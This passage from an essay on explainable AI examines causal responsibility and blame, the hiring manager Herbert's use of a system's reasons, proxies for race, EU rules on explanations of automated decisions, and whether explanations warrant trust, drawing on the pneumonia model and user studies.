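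The explanation we need therefore depends on the kind of responsibility. To establish causal responsibility, we need to know what produced this particular output. To decide whether to blame the person who relied on it, we also need to know what she knew or could have found out. The legal rule determines what a court needs to know. If the keeper is liable whatever happened inside the car's software, the court doesn't need an explanation of the software.

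### When two reasons each suffice

Actual causation concerns what caused one particular outcome, rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind. The simplest test, Lewis's, is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause.

Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who earns less than £50,000 or has an unpaid debt. An applicant earns £40,000 and has an unpaid debt. Changing only her income or only her debt would not have changed the decision, because the other was enough for a refusal. Under the simple test, a factor is a cause only if the output would have been different without it, so neither her income nor her debt counts as a cause of the refusal, even though nothing else caused it.

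Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting us change other facts before we apply it. If the applicant had no debt, the refusal would depend on her income, so her income counts as a cause. To avoid counting too many things as causes, they require that the other changes leave the outcome unchanged as long as the supposed cause stays as it was. This condition holds here because the model would still refuse an applicant who earned £40,000 and had no debt.

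Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this definition into a measure. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for him has a degree of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In the loan example we must change one other fact, so income and debt each have a degree of 1/2. If the applicant had also failed a third test that was enough for a refusal, each reason would have a degree of 1/3.

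A degree of responsibility of 1/2 means that the refusal was one change away from depending on the debt. The degrees are not shares of a total, since the six in the 6–5 election add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities either.

A counterfactual explanation is enough to tell the applicant how to get a loan. She would need to raise her income and pay the debt, since neither change alone would be enough. But suppose the second sufficient reason for refusal was her race instead of a debt. The lender could truthfully say that it would have refused her anyway because of her income. The simple test would support this defence, whereas Halpern and Pearl's definition counts her race as a cause of the refusal.

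The order in which a program runs its checks can also matter. For example, the program might check for debts first and, if it finds one, refuse without looking at income. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so her throw is a cause and Billy's is not, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

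Halpern and Pearl's definition gives this result because it also takes into account the events between the throws and the outcome. For Billy's throw to count as a cause, we would have to suppose that Suzy didn't throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we keep that fact while removing Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. In the same way, the program never used the applicant's income, so the debt alone caused the refusal. A program that always checked both facts would make the same decisions as this one, so nobody could tell the two apart by submitting forms. GPT-2's name-mover heads are like Suzy's throw, since they supplied an answer that backup heads would otherwise have supplied.

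In this version, the debt's degree of responsibility depends on which hypothetical cases we allow. It is 1 if we allow a case in which the income check fails to detect a low income, and 1/2 if we exclude such malfunctions. Chockler and Halpern prefer to exclude unreasonable cases, but someone must still judge which cases are unreasonable.

### From cause to blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, because it depends on what a person believed before she acted. They list the situations she thought possible and average her degree of responsibility over them:

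degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

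Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 10% chance that her bank's model recommends refusals because of race. If it does, following its recommendation makes her fully responsible, in the causal sense, for a discriminatory refusal. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.1. If she had first read a faithful explanation that cited race, her degree of blame would have been 1. The explanation changes her degree of blame but not what caused the recommendation.

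She might also have failed to read an explanation that was available. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If we go by what he believed, his degree of blame for the patient's death is 0. If the danger was well documented, a lawyer could argue that we should go by what he ought to have known, which would make his degree of blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which we should use.

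The formula leaves out intentions and alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a theory of moral responsibility. They write that President Truman was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

### Weighing a system's reasons

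Baum and colleagues ask what a person must know before we can blame her for a decision that she based on an AI system's recommendation. Their main example involves Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a senior job. If a fully automated system rejects April because of her race, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close such gaps because people who can expect blame will take more care, and because April deserves to have someone admit the wrong and make amends. Unlike the victim of a natural disaster, she was harmed by a system that people built and chose to use.

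Baum and colleagues think it will often be unfair to blame the developers. Many people contribute to a system, and they may be unable to foresee a particular output. They may even have built the least biased system possible, which still treats a few people unfairly. Baum and colleagues think it is better, in most high-stakes cases, for a person like Herbert to make the final decision. They allow exceptions where there is no time for this, as in some emergencies involving self-driving cars, or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

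Giving Herbert the final decision isn't enough, because people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Suppose Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited system that has a hidden bias. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible only for the rejection.

Herbert's position is worse when he and the system disagree. In Baum and colleagues' fuller example, he ranks April among the top three applicants because she has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert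 can't tell which. Whether he keeps April or rejects her, his choice is arbitrary, and he can't know whether he is wronging her or harming the company. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the decision in the sense that would justify blame.

They recommend giving Herbert the system's reasons, meaning the information that led to its recommendation and supported it. They don't assume that software is aware of reasons. Information counts as a system's reason if it plays the right part in determining the output, even if it is false. Other kinds of explanation could also make Herbert responsible if he interpreted them properly, but people normally exchange reasons when they disagree.

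The example shows why causal facts about the model may not be enough. Suppose Herbert learns that April would have made the system's shortlist if she had never worked abroad. This correctly identifies a cause of her ranking, but it doesn't tell him whether the system has found a real drawback or learned a prejudice. If he also learns that applicants like her usually leave within a year, he can compare that with his own reasons, and he might decide that a year of her work is worth having. That pattern comes from the records of earlier employees, so he can't find it in April's application. Herbert therefore needs to know both that the system treated work abroad as a disadvantage and what made it do so.

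Correct causal information is still necessary. Baum and colleagues require an explanation to cite what contributed to the recommendation, not a reason invented afterwards. If the system responded to April's race but the explanation given was that she would soon leave, Herbert would be weighing a reason that had played no part in the recommendation, and he still wouldn't know that he was discriminating.

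One objection is that Herbert could follow either his own judgment or the system's, depending on which has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but the two records may be equally good, and it is hard to establish how often anyone has chosen the best applicant. Another objection is that disagreements are rare. They reply that if the system helps only when it agrees with Herbert, there is no point in combining the two. This goes too far, because a disagreement could prompt Herbert to reread April's application or consult a colleague, which might improve his decision even if he never learned the system's reasons.

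Herbert's ignorance also probably doesn't clear him completely, since he knows that such systems can have hidden biases. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know whether a car is coming, but we blame her if she hits one. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, Herbert would likewise bear some blame, in proportion to the risk he saw. Unlike the driver, who could have stayed safely in her lane, he runs a risk whichever applicant he chooses. But he may have been able to ask for an explanation or put off the decision. If his employer allowed neither, it seems fairer to blame the managers who put him in that position.

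Baum and colleagues also consider whether their account lets developers and companies off too lightly. They answer that it describes one good way to make sure somebody is responsible and doesn't rule out other ways. Developers who could have prevented a harm may share the blame, and the law may hold a company liable even if none of its staff is morally responsible.

### When a postcode stands in for race

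A system can disadvantage Black applicants without using their race as an input. Baum and colleagues mention systems that give weight to an applicant's university, hobbies or postcode. If an explanation listed these, Herbert might notice that the university was historically Black and check how the system ranks similar candidates from other universities. The list would give him reason for suspicion, but it wouldn't show that race had made a difference.

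The evidence a claim needs depends on whether it is about a group or a person. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from the north of a town and refuses everyone from the south. Two racial groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay a loan. In the first group 80% live in the north, compared with 20% in the second. Within each group, people in both parts of town are equally likely to repay, so the model approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers in the first group and 10 of the 50 in the second.

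Baum and colleagues' rough definition of unfair bias covers this case. They call a model unfairly biased against a group if it treats the group's members statistically worse without justification, for instance by making more mistakes about them. An auditor can show such a bias without changing anyone's race or explaining why the groups live apart. But the auditor does need to know applicants' races, which developers often don't record, and has to estimate whether people whom the lender refused would have repaid. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes part of this easier by allowing more companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, though only exceptionally and with strict safeguards.

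An applicant who says that the lender refused her because of her race is making a different claim. A clerk can change her postcode, rerun the model and show that her address made the difference. But her claim also requires that her race affected her address, and the model contains no information about that. Landlords in the north may have turned her away because she is Black. Or her grandparents may have settled in the south to work at the docks, in which case her ancestry explains both her race and her address. The lender's records could be the same in both cases.

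To settle the matter by experiment, someone would have to intervene on race, and Holland and Rubin doubt that this has a clear meaning. A researcher could intervene on something more definite, such as what landlords believe, by sending them identical enquiries under names that suggest different races and comparing the replies. If the names don't also suggest other differences, such as wealth, the experiment shows whether perceived race affects who can rent in the north. It can't show how race affects a person's life through her upbringing, schooling or inheritance, because changing a name doesn't change those. We therefore have to break "race made a difference" into narrower claims, only some of which we can test this way.

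A proxy can also be one of several sufficient reasons for a decision. Suppose the model refuses southerners and also refuses anyone with an unpaid debt, and the applicant is a southerner with an unpaid debt. If she were of a different race, she might have had a northern address, but the model would still have refused her because of the debt. By the simple test, her race made no difference. If her race did affect her address, Halpern and Pearl's definition counts her race as a cause of the refusal, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Beckers suggests using actual causation in this way to improve path-specific counterfactual fairness, a standard for judging whether a sensitive characteristic affected a decision by an unfair route.

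### What European law requires

The leading ruling on explanations of automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling took no action, and CK went to court again.

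The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the firm's account. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires.

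The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and clear, and must let her tell which of her data the firm used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not readily understand it. The Court added that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

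The Court's ruling comes close to requiring causal explanations, though the Court did not explicitly ask for them. An explanation of what the firm "actually applied" must be true of the system, not merely plausible. A statement of how different data would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation of the model. A lender could not safely use such a statement to hide its use of race, as Baron's bank did with Alex, because the applicant must also be able to tell which of her data the lender used. But a lender whose model used only postcode could comply without mentioning race, and the ruling doesn't require the lender to investigate why people live where they do.

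Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that such rights offer weak protection because they typically don't require an explanation to be faithful to the model. He also argues that nobody can contest a decision using a post-hoc explanation, since challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation only challenges an approximation of the model. The words "actually applied" count against the first claim, at least for decisions the ruling covers. The second claim is too broad, because a clerk who corrects an error in the file and reruns the model is testing the model directly.

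Leonelli proposes that institutions write down the permitted reasoning in advance, as a network of variables with stated probabilities, and make language models follow it. A person denied benefits could then dispute a particular variable or link. A language model would still have to translate the person's documents into values for those variables, which Leonelli acknowledges is an unsolved problem.

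The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that people make using a system's output, as Herbert does. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Springlex's *Recital 171*, the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights.

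Article 86 requires meaningful information and doesn't mention causes. An organisation would find it hard to describe a system's role truthfully without saying whether its output affected the decision, but could probably describe the "main elements" of the decision without listing every cause. The article also doesn't resolve cases where two reasons were each sufficient for the decision. If Herbert had already decided to reject April and the system then recommended rejection, he could say that its role was negligible because he would have rejected her anyway.

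It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the amending regulation of July 2026 did not change its wording. But that regulation delayed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, along with most of the duties of those who make and use them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the December date for the rules on these systems as a whole. A bank could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

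Under the amended Act, organisations that use high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start to apply are exempt until the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption includes Article 86, so a bank that kept an old model unchanged might never owe its applicants an explanation under the Act. The applicants would still have their GDPR rights if the decision was fully automated. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them is also postponed until December 2027, so until then many may not know that there is anything to ask about.

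## When an explanation justifies trust

Herbert, the personnel manager, had to decide how far to trust a system's recommendation before acting on it. Doctors and loan officers face the same decision. As Afroogh and colleagues note, the DARPA programme that shaped XAI made users' trust its central aim. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

### Feeling, reliance and warrant

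"Trust" can refer to a feeling, which researchers measure by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I trust the algorithm". Reliance is behaviour, so a nurse who acts on a monitor's readings relies on it even if she distrusts it and uses it only because she has no alternative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends will usually be right, but her reliance is not appropriate in this sense.

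Neither the feeling nor the behaviour shows that a system deserves trust. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. A doctor's trust in a diagnostic system is justified if she has good evidence that the system is trustworthy, and warranted if its trustworthiness causes her to believe in it. The paper takes the idea of warranted trust from Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who propose testing for it with an intervention that makes the system less trustworthy, to see whether people then trust it less. A doctor who stops checking a system because she likes its interface would fail this test, since she would also trust a bad system with the same interface.

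A system can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. A lender's model might deserve trust to predict defaults but not to treat racial groups equally.

### The doctor's trust and the patient's

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a doctor's own trust in a system. An explanation doesn't make the system more accurate, and developers can measure accuracy without one. An explanation may help the doctor examine a suspicious output, but examining outputs is monitoring, which is the opposite of trust as they define it.

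A patient, however, has to trust the doctor and the system together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about whether a skin lesion is cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. An explanation method shows him that the pixels that mattered most to the prediction are far from the lesion. He concludes that those pixels have nothing to do with cancer and follows his own judgment. The explanation makes the doctor and system more reliable together by giving him a reason not to trust the system in this case. Patients can have better grounds to trust AI-assisted diagnosis if doctors don't trust the AI completely.

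The dermatologist needs a faithful map, but some maps highlight cues the model doesn't use. The argument about the doctor's own trust also assumes that accuracy tests are enough to establish how reliable a system is. Ferrario and Loi are right that a readable model with little testing doesn't deserve more trust than an opaque one that has succeeded in many different settings. But if two models have passed the same tests, an explanation might show that one of them will fail in a setting nobody tested.

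### The pneumonia model

In the 1990s American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use.

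Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 20% would die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients is correct, and it will pass any test on new records from the same hospitals. If a hospital uses the prediction to send an asthma patient home, her risk is 20%, because that decision removes the intensive care that made the prediction accurate.

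The main argument that causal explanations justify trust rests on cases like this one. A correlate predicts an outcome only while whatever connects the two stays the same, but Afroogh and colleagues describe causal relations as stable under intervention. Someone who knows what a model relies on, and how that relates to the outcome, can work out which changes would make the model fail.

This takes two pieces of causal knowledge. The first, about the model, is that a record of asthma lowers the predicted risk. The second, about the world, is that asthma patients survive because of intensive care, not because of their asthma. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model provides only the first, so a doctor has to supply the second. In the actual case, the researchers learned about the asthma rule from a readable model, not from a post-hoc explanation of a neural network.

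### Tested reliability without explanation

The philosopher Alex London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. He points out that medicine often succeeds without good causal models by relying on associations that tests have confirmed, as Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) report in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. Demanding explanations could delay systems that would help patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose view Ferrario and Loi discuss, similarly hold that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them, and that doctors can establish this reliability without seeing inside the system.

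Drugs are the usual comparison. Afroogh and colleagues observe that doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical testing showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

The comparison supports less than it seems to, because testing a model on past records doesn't provide the causal evidence that a randomised drug trial does. The drug trial is an intervention, so it shows that the drug causes recovery, and doctors can prescribe it without knowing its mechanism. An equivalent trial would randomly assign some hospitals to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on past records. A trial could have exposed the danger, but only by harming patients with asthma.

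London's critics want more than accuracy. According to Mattioli and Pelillo, Christian Herzog argues that trust also requires justification, transparency and accountability, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to offer causal hypotheses that scientists can test. The critics could also argue that even a good trial only shows how a model performs under similar conditions, so a model that passes in one country may fail in another where doctors treat asthma differently.

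A defender of testing can reply that partial causal knowledge has the same gap. Learning about the asthma rule didn't tell the researchers what else the neural networks had learned, which was one reason they rejected the networks. Experiments on a network's components likewise cover only the inputs and interventions tested.

Neither a test score nor causal knowledge guarantees that a model will succeed in new conditions. But a test score does not show which change would make the model fail. A hospital that knows why asthma patients survived knows which change to worry about and what to test next. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful for directing tests and revealing faults.

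### Explanations without content

People often respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies," which gave them no new information.

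Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group received no explanations. A second received empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third received fuller explanations, including how certain the app was.

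| Explanations | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Full | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the full explanations described a process that didn't exist, and none of the trust they produced was warranted. Most people who reported trusting the recommendations didn't choose the salad, which shows how far reported trust can differ from reliance. Eiband and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the stakes low.

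Empty or false explanations don't always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People given bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none.

An unfamiliar explanation can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how well it performed.

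### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used car prices were reasonable. An AI system gave them advice that was correct for three in four cars, and half the participants also saw explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they didn't raise rejection of wrong advice, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them.

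Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points. Since most of the advice was correct, people could improve their results just by agreeing more often. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, while always following the AI would have been right 75% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This reduced how often people rejected wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

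A language model wrote these explanations along with its verdicts, and nobody established that they identified what determined the verdicts. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) instead used SHAP scores as explanations. In the study, 200 people judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, and explanations made the system seem more transparent. Among people who considered the system similarly competent and similarly responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent less often abandoned a correct answer for the system's wrong one. But people who found it more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs went with making this mistake more often. Overall, greater perceived transparency went with more such mistakes. The researchers randomised only who received explanations, so the links between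 these perceptions and the mistakes are correlations.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. In comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In those with the highest risk it was 0.28, so weak methods may account for some of the apparent benefit.

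Feature scores and similar explanations had an average effect of 0.11 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but the difference could be due to chance. Haag's categories mix causal and non-causal explanations, because a feature score may reflect either an intervention or an association. Greta Warren's drink-driving experiment also doesn't compare causal with non-causal explanations, because both its causal and its counterfactual explanations described what the prediction depended on. A direct test would give one group faithful explanations and another equally plausible but unfaithful ones, then compare how often each group rejected wrong advice.

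*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that the form of a counterfactual explanation can affect reliance. People relied on an AI system more when explanations gave an interval of values than when they had no explanation, though greater reliance is an improvement only when the system's advice is correct. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect, and the effect of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid important features.

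### The call to stop explaining models to users

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop offering users post-hoc explanations as a basis for trust, although developers can still use the same methods to find faults. They argue that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful will overwhelm users, and one simple enough to follow will misrepresent the model. They also see a paradox in using a simple model to explain an opaque one. If the two match perfectly, one of them is unnecessary, as Rudin argued. If they don't, we need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

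They support these arguments with evidence of harm. For example, explanations led doctors to rely too heavily on sepsis prediction models that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. In a study of 457 clinicians, biased AI advice with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't protect the clinicians from the biased advice, but showing that the explanations did harm would require comparing this drop with the effect of the same advice without them.

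Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test systems and certify their performance. Patients could then rely on certified systems through doctors they already trust, as they do with drugs. Some reformers would instead keep the explanations and have experts check them. Afroogh and colleagues object that an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only gives misinformation more authority.

The paradox is unconvincing because we can check an explanation without a third model, as the clerk did by editing the postcode field. A simple explanation can also be faithful if it answers a narrow question. The evidence about users is more persuasive, and Haag's results support it. But certification has the same weakness as other tests. Experts who compared the pneumonia model's predictions with hospital records would have certified it. They would have needed some idea of what the model relied on to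 choose better tests.

Hatherley and colleagues, who had defended post-hoc explanations in medicine a year earlier, give the best answer to the call. In a chest X-ray study they cite, experts who saw highlighted images were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Mishra's explanations did not improve this appropriate reliance among people who were not car professionals. The X-ray result shows that explanations can help some users, but Haag's average suggests that nobody should expect this by default.

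Hatherley and colleagues would supplement explanations with information about who built a system, what data it learned from, how reliable it is and which unusual cases it handles badly. A doctor who knew that the asthma patients in the pneumonia records had usually gone to intensive care would have good reason not to send an asthma patient home on the model's advice, even without an explanation of any of its outputs.
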